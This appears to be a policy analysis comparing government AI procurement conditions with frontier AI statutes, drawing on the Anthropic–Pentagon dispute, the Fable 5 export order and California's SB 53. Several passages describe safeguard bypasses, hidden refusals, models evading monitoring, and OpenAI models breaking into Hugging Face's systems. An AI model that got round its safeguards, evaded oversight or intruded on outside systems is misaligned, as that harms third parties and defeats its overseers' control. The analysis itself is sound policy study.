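The Pentagon mainly argues that the president and his appointees should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack might not have time for that call.

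The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold critical technology, change it or attach conditions to it can endanger operations even without intending sabotage.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, it told the Pentagon that AI enables things that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

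The Pentagon has a good reason not to depend on a company that might object during an operation. But it had worked under the two limits since 2024 without treating them as a security risk, and it could have let the agreement lapse and bought elsewhere. Trump and Hegseth instead tried to cut the company off from other agencies and from military contractors' private business, and much of the litigation is about those further steps.

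### OpenAI accepts "any lawful use"

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement hours after Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to Tillipman, OpenAI disclosed only parts of the text and did not say what type of contract it was. The disclosed parts allow any lawful use and address surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies.

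Altman posted amendments by March 2. By then, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some users had started a boycott. The amendments forbid the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" to spy on Americans in the United States. OpenAI says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

Tillipman doubts that the new wording would restrain the government much. Because of the word "intentionally", the ban might not cover information about Americans that the system turns up while doing something else. The ban also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", and the Pentagon is the first to interpret those laws. If OpenAI disagreed, it would probably have to contest the interpretation months or years later.

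She thinks OpenAI's technical controls may offer better protection. OpenAI says it provides the model only through the cloud, controls access to it and can update the filters that detect forbidden uses. But Hegseth asks in his memo for models without such constraints, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's controls or the memo would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful use.

Competition also weakens a developer's position. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. A buyer with several capable suppliers can choose the one with the fewest conditions. In this case, the pressure for stricter terms came from employees and customers, not from the government.

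### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April order in which the D.C. Circuit judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges declined to suspend the designation during the case. They considered the financial harm to one company "relatively contained" compared with having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

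| | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and a designation under a defence procurement law | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for public criticism | No violation |
| Due process | The government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond | No violation |
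| Fear of sabotage | Without a sound basis | Reasonable |
| Result | The court blocked the ban and the order to contractors, and set aside the designation | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts |
| Next step | A government appeal was pending in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The government first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government stopped defending that claim. It then argued that Anthropic might build hidden problems into a future model. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

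Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to Defense News, he also worried that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

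The government's remaining argument also weakens the case for relying on testing. If the Pentagon's testers might miss a refusal that a developer had trained into a model, CAISI's testers might also miss a dangerous ability, although a refusal the developer had deliberately hidden should be harder to find.

Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also act. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of a July hearing, mentions language in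 next year's defence bill that would bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could therefore prefer a rival with fewer limits, as long as it was not punishing Anthropic for its speech.

### The June memorandum

Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 took up several of the Pentagon's concerns. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies whose pattern of conduct conflicts with its AI policies. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* does not mention this provision but describes several others. One of these requires agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on.

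The approval rule addresses the danger that even a well-meant update could break something in the middle of an operation, but it could also delay a safety fix. A developer that found a serious flaw in a model the military was using might need permission to change or withdraw it, and the officials deciding could be the ones relying on the model.

The provision on ending contracts could help or harm safety, depending on what counts as a "pattern of conduct". The phrase might cover repeatedly supplying insecure models, and agencies should stop buying from a company that does that, but it might also cover repeatedly refusing military uses. After what happened to Anthropic, developers will probably worry more about the second reading.

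The memorandum also directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly from several vendors. The Pentagon had already announced agreements with eight AI companies in May for its classified networks. Having more suppliers could make an agency stricter, since dropping one of eight would disrupt its work less than dropping its only one. In March, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. But having eight suppliers also makes it easier for the Pentagon to drop a cautious one.

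### How far the dispute bears on testing

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about what the government could do with Claude. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that the Pentagon asked the company to skip a test for biological weapons or cyberattack abilities. In a dispute over such a test, the agency would be asking for caution and the developer would be resisting, so the episode doesn't prove that the Pentagon would waive a failed safety test.

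It does show that a supplier's caution can provoke an agency when that caution denies the agency something it wants. The agency in this case accounts for almost all of the potential value of federal AI contracts, so its attitude matters more than any other buyer's.

Hegseth's January memo is more direct evidence about testing. In a passage quoted by Tillipman, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making a model reliably do what people intend. An official who followed that guidance would be reluctant to delay the best available model for two months while CAISI finished its tests.

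Agencies also have ordinary reasons to want fewer safeguards than the public gets. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to make the model usable for the agency's work. On Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, a monitoring system records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and the system cannot intervene, while the commercial version can sometimes block harmful activity as it happens. Looser limits may be sensible for vetted staff, but customers who need them are unlikely to ask developers for stricter safeguards.

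### Caution that serves the buyer

Defenders of purchasing conditions can reply that agencies have their own reasons to want safe models. This interest is real, because an unreliable model could get soldiers killed. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting its security clearance. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before deployment with prompts that imitate real tasks. They compare its answers with answers from earlier models and from people. The June memorandum calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable".

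The reply works well for some of the severe risks. A military has good reason to fear a model that escapes its operators' control, so it should welcome tests for that. It should also want developers to protect their model weights, because an enemy with a stolen copy could look for weaknesses in the systems the military uses.

The Pentagon has less to gain from caution about other risks. It would not do its job much better if it learned that the public version of a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. The military carries out cyberattacks itself, so it may even want a model that is good at them. A purchasing condition written around the buyer's own needs would probably cover reliability and security well but misuse by the public poorly.

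### Who should run the tests?

Agencies could reduce the conflict by leaving the tests to a separate body. GSA has partly done this for its USAi platform through the March agreement with CAISI. CAISI doesn't need a particular model to process claims or plan operations, so it can report a bad result without losing a tool it depends on.

However, GSA still decides which models to offer. In October it expanded its agreement with Anthropic at a steep discount, and officials who have just negotiated a bargain may be reluctant to withdraw the product. GSA can also remove a model for reasons unrelated to testing. On February 27 it suspended all Anthropic models on USAi and said publicly that it stood with the president. Separate testing does little to resolve the conflict if the buyer can ignore the results.

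CAISI is not completely independent of buyers either. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which buys AI, and several of the department's offices removed Anthropic's products after Trump's order. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, which may make it reluctant to upset the developers it tests.

The NSA has a more obvious double role, since its director decides which models count as covered under the June executive order and the agency uses frontier models in its own work. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos around April, although the NSA belongs to the department that had just designated Anthropic a risk. The agency's knowledge of cyberattacks is a good reason to involve it, but part of its job is to break into foreign computer systems, so it may want the same abilities that make a model dangerous.

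This would not necessarily make the NSA lenient. An agency that wants new tools has a reason to apply the "covered" label broadly, because the government can get early access to covered models. It has less reason to ask a developer to weaken a model's hacking skills, or to tell the public what the model can do. Tillipman's preferred system would limit the problem, because the NSA would contribute information about threats but not run the tests.

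Congress has separated testing from buying before. In 1983 it created a Pentagon office, independent of the services that buy weapons, to oversee realistic tests of new weapons and report to Congress. The office still depends on the defense secretary for its staff, which Hegseth cut by about half in 2025.

According to Jotwell, Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent regulator that would set mandatory requirements for the public sector's use of AI and authorise systems before departments deploy them. A department could then no longer waive a safety rule because it badly wanted a system. An American agency could promise to treat a failed CAISI test as final but then break that promise for a model it considered essential. The president could order every agency to respect the result and later exempt the Pentagon. Taking the decision away from both the agency and the president would require a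 statute.

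## How do contracts and statutes compare in enforcement, openness and permanence?

Safety rules in a contract are enforced mostly by the customer, which may want the product more than the safeguard, while regulators and judges enforce those in a statute. Contracts and statutes also differ in how much outsiders can see and how easily a new administration can drop the rules.

### What an agency can do about a broken promise

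Suppose a developer has promised the benefits agency that CAISI will test every new model before delivery, and then delivers one that CAISI has not tested. The agency can quickly refuse the model and withhold payment, but this matters only if it owes a significant sum. Under a deal like OpenAI's $1 offer in 2025, it would owe almost nothing.

The agency can also end the contract. Under an ordinary federal contract, it can do so for the government's convenience, without proving a breach. At an illustrative profit margin of 40%, losing a contract worth $100 million a year would cost the developer about $110,000 a day in profit. Termination is less predictable under other transaction agreements because, as Tillipman points out, the parties have only the termination rights and dispute procedures they negotiated. If the model is part of another company's product, the agency's contract is with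 that company, and the developer's duties depend on a separate commercial agreement.

A harsher remedy is debarment, which excludes a company from new awards across the government, usually for up to three years. It is meant to protect the government rather than to punish the company, so a developer that had fixed its testing could argue that the government no longer needed protection. An agency head can also make an exception for a compelling reason, and many officials would count access to the best available model as one.

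Enforcement under the False Claims Act depends less on the agency. If the developer falsely certified that CAISI had tested the model, the Justice Department could sue, and so could a whistleblower on the government's behalf. But the Supreme Court held in *Escobar* that if the government pays in full when it knows about a violation, this is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that knew the test was missing and paid anyway could therefore weaken either suit. The act also punishes false claims rather than danger, so a developer that honestly reported a terrible test result would not have violated it.

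An agency that depends on a model is unlikely to use the harsher remedies. Even when President Trump wanted to cut Anthropic off, he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. An agency could make enforcement easier by agreeing in advance on a smaller penalty, such as a price cut for each week a test is late.

### Fines and court orders

Officials can fine a developer without losing the use of its model, but a fine has to be large to change a frontier developer's behaviour. The minimum is $100,000 a day in Senator Warner's July bill and $1 million a day in Hawley and Blumenthal's. The smaller amount is about the same as the daily profit from that $100 million contract. A new model that added 5% to Anthropic's revenue would bring in about $3.7 million a day in profit at the same margin, so a developer that paid only the minimum fine under either bill would still make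 money by breaking the law.

A court order is harder to treat as a business expense, because a judge can require the developer to withdraw the model and impose rising fines for contempt if it refuses.

### A worked example of a statute

The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a blueprint in August 2026 that shows how these powers might fit together. It is an outline rather than a bill, and it does not specify penalty amounts. It would cover developers above its thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in yearly training spending, whether or not they sell to the government.

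Each developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The framework would also have to state which test results would make the developer act. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks, but under the blueprint a federal regulator would set minimum standards for what the frameworks must achieve.

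Government examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The group models this on the Federal Reserve, which assigns permanent teams of supervisors to the largest banks. Accredited private firms could later take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would always decide whether a framework is good enough.

If the standards missed an urgent danger, a senior official named in the statute could order the developer to stop training a model, stop using it internally or withdraw it from the public. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period.

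This is a good way to let officials act quickly without giving them the final decision. But another part of the blueprint could undermine it. If a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the group wants further development or deployment to stop until they settle the dispute. Unless Congress added a deadline, an examiner could delay a model for longer than 72 hours by disputing a safeguard, without showing a judge evidence of imminent harm.

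### The order against Fable 5

The Commerce Department had already stopped a frontier model that summer without a contract or a new law. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It also gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

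At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, even one of its own employees in the United States, could use either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department threatened the company with prosecution. An agency that ends a contract cannot threaten its supplier with prosecution for continuing to serve other customers.

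The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

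Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. The department had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power.

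In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face. He thought it fitted model weights best, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the department's likely theory "a considerable stretch". A software company with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

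The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks described it as making a cyber weapon operable and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the finding minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. That is strong evidence for its view if the tests were fair, but Anthropic ran them itself and had a lot of revenue at stake.

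On June 26 the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, though Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 stayed restricted. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests.

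The order lasted 18 days. Under the August blueprint, the government would have had until the evening of June 15 to go to court, where a judge could have heard Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same thing. The government might still have won, but it would have had to explain its case.

The episode weakens the argument that contracts are the only quick option while Congress is stalled. It also put an implied threat of restrictions behind the voluntary testing scheme in the June order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not follow the scheme. Developers with no federal contracts also have reason to take that warning seriously.

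### Who can see the rule?

The Fable 5 order was direct control, but it was as secretive as any contract. The order letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the public could read it only after Bloomberg obtained a copy. A letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) shows that members of Congress relied on public accounts and outside experts to describe the action when they questioned the department on June 18. Kessler told the hearing that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and did not have to.

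The U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from the usual duty to take public comment and from the ordinary statute for challenging agency decisions in court. A company can still argue that the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but it cannot use the standard claim that a decision was arbitrary. A frontier AI statute with the same exemptions would be no more open than a contract.

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to contracts, including purchasing rules, from public comment, on the theory that the government is managing its own business. But under a separate procurement law in the U.S. Code, a purchasing policy with a significant effect on contractors generally cannot take effect until 60 days after an agency publishes it, and the public must have at least 30 days to comment.

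That law covers general policies, regulations, procedures and forms, so it doesn't apply to terms that one agency negotiates with one developer. Officials can also waive it in "urgent and compelling circumstances", though they have to call the rule temporary and take comments afterwards.

Agencies can also use deviations from the FAR to change their contracting rules before formal rulemaking. During the administration's overhaul of the regulation, officials posted model text and generally gave each agency 30 days to adopt it, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*. Agencies began using the new text in 2025. Formal rulemaking, with public comment, did not begin until June 23, 2026, as Wiley reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

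Suppose a university researcher wants to know if an agency makes its AI supplier test whether its models help with biological weapons. She can find a notice of the award on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website. National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) says that agencies would still have to post these notices under the proposed rules, although they could stop publicly announcing their largest awards. The notice won't include the safety terms. She can request the contract under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may black out commercial or security details. If she learns that the agency waived the test, she probably can't sue, because bid protests are for companies that had a real chance of winning the contract.

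A classified threshold makes the process less open, even to companies. Under the June order, the NSA director can decide that a model is a "covered frontier model" even if its developer did not ask for a decision, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". Tillipman explains that a company could challenge how an agency scored its bid but might never see the benchmark behind the score. She accepts secret test questions but objects to keeping the standard itself secret and leaving companies no real way to contest the result.

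A statute could make more information public than contracts do, without publishing anything dangerous. Under the August blueprint, a researcher could read every developer's framework in a public catalogue, along with test results for publicly released models. Much would stay confidential. Developers would file quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research, but the public would get only a summary of the parts on safety and oversight and an annual report that combined the companies' figures.

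### How each rule ends

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | The agency and the company together, or the agency alone by ending the contract | OpenAI announced its Pentagon terms on February 27, 2026, and amendments by March 2 |
| Executive order | The president | President Biden issued an AI safety order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
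| Statute | Congress, usually with the president's signature | Congress passed the Export Administration Act in 1979 and repealed most of it on August 13, 2018 |

OpenAI's amendments made its terms stricter, so the ease of changing a contract can also help safety. If testers discovered a new kind of attack, an agency could add a term to its next contract within days. But officials can remove a term just as quickly, and the public might not find out.

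Biden's order requiring developers to report on their largest training runs and their safety tests lasted about 15 months. His budget office's memo to agencies buying AI was also replaced under Trump. Notice & Comment recounts that Biden's memo told agencies to require documentation about some of the AI they bought, and that Trump's replacement dealt mainly with privacy, government data and American-made products. Revoking an order does not rewrite contracts already signed, so a clause in one can remain in force until the contract ends or the parties amend it.

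The Export Administration Act was on the books for almost 39 years, but Congress let its main powers expire in 2001, and for most of the next 17 years presidents kept the export rules going under emergency powers. Congress finds it hard to agree, which makes a statute hard to repeal but may also keep Congress from updating or renewing it.

This is a serious problem for frontier AI. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, concedes that developers release models every few months while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also become outdated if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. Under the August blueprint, the regulator would regularly review the threshold and the safety standards so that Congress would not have to amend the law each time.

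The blueprint would also stop the regulator from making the standards less protective or dropping any of the five risks. That would limit what a hostile administration could do, but it could also keep a mistaken rule in place. Suppose the regulator required a filter as strict as the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, and later found that it blocked thousands of harmless requests for every dangerous one. The blueprint would allow a looser technical rule if the public stayed equally safe, but that could be difficult to prove, and an official might rather keep a bad rule than take the blame for relaxing it.

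The whole regime would expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. A law passed in 2027 would last through at least two presidential elections, much longer than Biden's order lasted. The deadline would make Congress reconsider a standard that had worked badly, but it would also let developers end the law just by persuading Congress not to act.

An administration can also leave a law in place and not use it. S&P Global, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in July that Kessler's bureau had added no company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. During that time the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. A lack of money, as well as of will, could weaken testing. Sexton says CAISI has a budget of $15 million and needs at least $100 million a year.

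A president who disliked the blueprint's regime could leave examiners' jobs unfilled and never issue an emergency order. Developers would still be legally required to publish their frameworks and report incidents, and the law would still protect employees who disclosed violations. A later president could start enforcing those requirements again without a new law from Congress or a new contract with each developer.

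## What happens in states that use both purchasing rules and frontier AI laws?

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have, and all three also buy AI for their own offices. They offer the closest available comparison of purchasing conditions and direct regulation, though a rough one, because only California's law is in force yet and a state buys far less AI than the Pentagon does. Comparing them with states that have only their purchases to work with can still show what officials ask of AI companies with and without a frontier AI law.

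### California's Senate Bill 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its narrower successor, SB 53, was introduced in January 2025 and became law that September, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Passing it took nine months, which is slower than adding a contract clause but much faster than Congress. Its modest requirements probably helped. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law.

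SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It may not punish employees in safety jobs for reporting such dangers to the authorities. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer tests for dangerous abilities and protects unreleased model weights.

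Some of these duties begin before a model goes on sale. The framework must cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of a new model that adds 5% to Anthropic's revenue, $1 million is less than seven hours' profit.

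SB 53 also lets each developer write the framework that the state will hold it to, and it doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a model before release. On outside testing, it is weaker than the contract condition Brad Carson proposed. It also penalizes only large developers. A company such as Safe Superintelligence, with no known product revenue, would have some duties once it started a big enough training run, but the state could not fine it under SB 53 for ignoring them.

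### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for the developers the act covers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

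Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two. Developers in New York and Illinois will therefore probably have to cover internal use in their frameworks too.

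A developer covered by all three laws has good reason to write one framework, meet New York's deadline everywhere and use the Illinois audit to reassure the other states. The strictest term in each law could then shape the company's conduct nationwide, even if no state buys anything from it.

How much the audits add will depend on what the auditors examine. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) criticises a similar audit in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. It points out that an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework would not notice if the developer had left too much out of its public reports.

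### What states ask of their suppliers

Governor Newsom signed California's newest purchasing policy, *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), on March 30. It gave two departments 120 days, until late July, to recommend certifications that the state might add to its contracting process. Companies would attest to and explain their policies for preventing misuse of their technology. The order lists illegal content (such as child sexual abuse material), harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties as problems to prevent.

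That list does not include severe risks. The order mentions public safety, and the list is open-ended, so officials could have added a question about biological weapons or cyberattacks. But Newsom did not ask them to, even though California's frontier AI law had been in force for three months.

Law firms disagreed about how much California's executive order on AI procurement did. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) told clients that it set new requirements for companies, while Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) called it "legally modest". Ropes & Gray's description fits the text better, because the order calls for recommendations and changes no contract by itself.

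Two other parts of the order deal more with the federal government. Newsom signed it less than four weeks after the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The order has California's chief information security officer review any new federal designation of this kind. If the officer finds it improper, state offices get guidance on how to keep buying from the company. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presents this as a way to separate the state's purchasing approvals from the federal government's. A state can therefore reduce the effect of a federal blacklisting, though its purchases are too small to replace the Pentagon's.

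The order also calls for ways to bar state contracts with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. This would be a supplier-wide condition, since the violation need not involve anything the state buys, but it would not address dangerous capabilities.

California's existing process for buying office AI tools assesses the use rather than the model. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* tells executive-branch offices to complete a risk assessment before they order from a set of pre-negotiated contracts. An office that rates its use as low risk keeps the form and goes ahead, while one that rates it as moderate or high risk must wait for the department's review. An office that wants a chatbot to draft letters could therefore buy one of the world's most capable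 models as a low-risk tool. That is sensible if the concern is a badly written letter, but the form would not show whether the same model could help someone outside the office attack a power grid.

New York's technology office has had a policy on agencies' use of AI since January 2024. It requires a risk assessment and human oversight, and focuses on fairness, privacy and security in the agencies' own work.

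Florida and Utah are useful comparisons because neither is among the three states with a frontier law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 AI contracts from those two states and California. It classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, 5.3% as transparency, 3% as cybersecurity and 2.4% as fairness and accountability. It reports no category for dangerous capabilities. Its proposed reforms, such as standard clauses and vendor fact sheets, mainly concern how fairly and openly agencies use AI.

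The contracts from Florida and Utah show no sign that states without a frontier law use purchasing conditions as a substitute. This is only weak evidence against the substitute claim, because some state contracts run for a decade or more and many will contain terms from before anyone worried about Mythos. State offices also have ordinary reasons to ask about other risks, since they use AI in schools, hospitals and courts, where a biased or error-prone system can hurt the people they serve.

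### One developer under both rules

Anthropic is based in San Francisco, trains frontier models and has far more than $500 million in revenue, so SB 53 applies to it in full. The table compares its duties under that law with the requirements it would face if it also sold to California's state government. The right-hand column combines the certifications Newsom asked for in March with the process for buying office tools.

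| Subject | Because it trains frontier models | If it also sells to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise its risk assessments with each new model | No added duty |
| Models used only inside the company | Cover them in the framework; send the state regular summaries | No added duty |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No added duty |
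| Illegal content, bias and civil rights | No duty under SB 53 | Attest to its policies and explain them, if the state adopts the certifications |
| The office's particular use of the model | No duty under SB 53 | The office assesses the risk, and the technology department reviews riskier uses |
| Breach | Up to $1 million per violation | Possible loss of state business |

Purchasing rules and frontier AI laws hardly overlap. Anthropic could stop selling to California and still have every duty under the frontier AI law, listed in the middle column. If it kept selling, the state would learn more about how it handles bias and illegal images but nothing more about whether its models could help someone make a weapon.

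California could connect its purchasing rules to its frontier AI law with little extra work. A purchasing office could ask bidders for the reports that SB 53 already requires them to publish, and rate a developer higher if outside assessors had found its safeguards adequate. It could also refuse to buy from a smaller frontier developer that ignored its duties under the law, which would partly make up for the lack of a penalty for those developers.

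### Contracts worth a million dollars

State contracts are also small. The Federation of American Scientists found a median value of about $1 million in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's 2023 dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The dataset covers AI contracts of all kinds, so much of the money presumably goes to companies that have never trained a frontier model.

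Suppose a state asked Anthropic to put the model it was buying through a special test, and this cost $5 million, the figure assumed earlier for complying with a product-level condition. At a 40% profit margin, Anthropic would make $400,000 on a $1 million contract, so it would need about 13 such contracts to cover the test. It would be much more willing to give the state a document it had already written for SB 53.

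The median is a poor guide to a state's largest purchases, and states can combine their buying power. The National Association of State Procurement Officials organises cooperative agreements, in which one state negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can use. A testing clause in such an agreement might spread to dozens of governments at once. The federation worries that a contract with weak terms would spread just as easily.

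### What happened after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, half a year after SB 53 took effect. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the breach, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. The breach seemed to be the kind of event the law was meant to address.

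The gap comes from how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for mass casualties or enormous damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. A break-in during a cybersecurity test could easily fall outside all of these categories if it injured nobody.

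The House proposal from June would close much of this gap. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) counts any loss of control, and any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. The rest of the draft draws heavily on SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power, large developers' revenue and catastrophic harm.

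California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI over the breach, and his office announced that it had demanded information from the company (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November. The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

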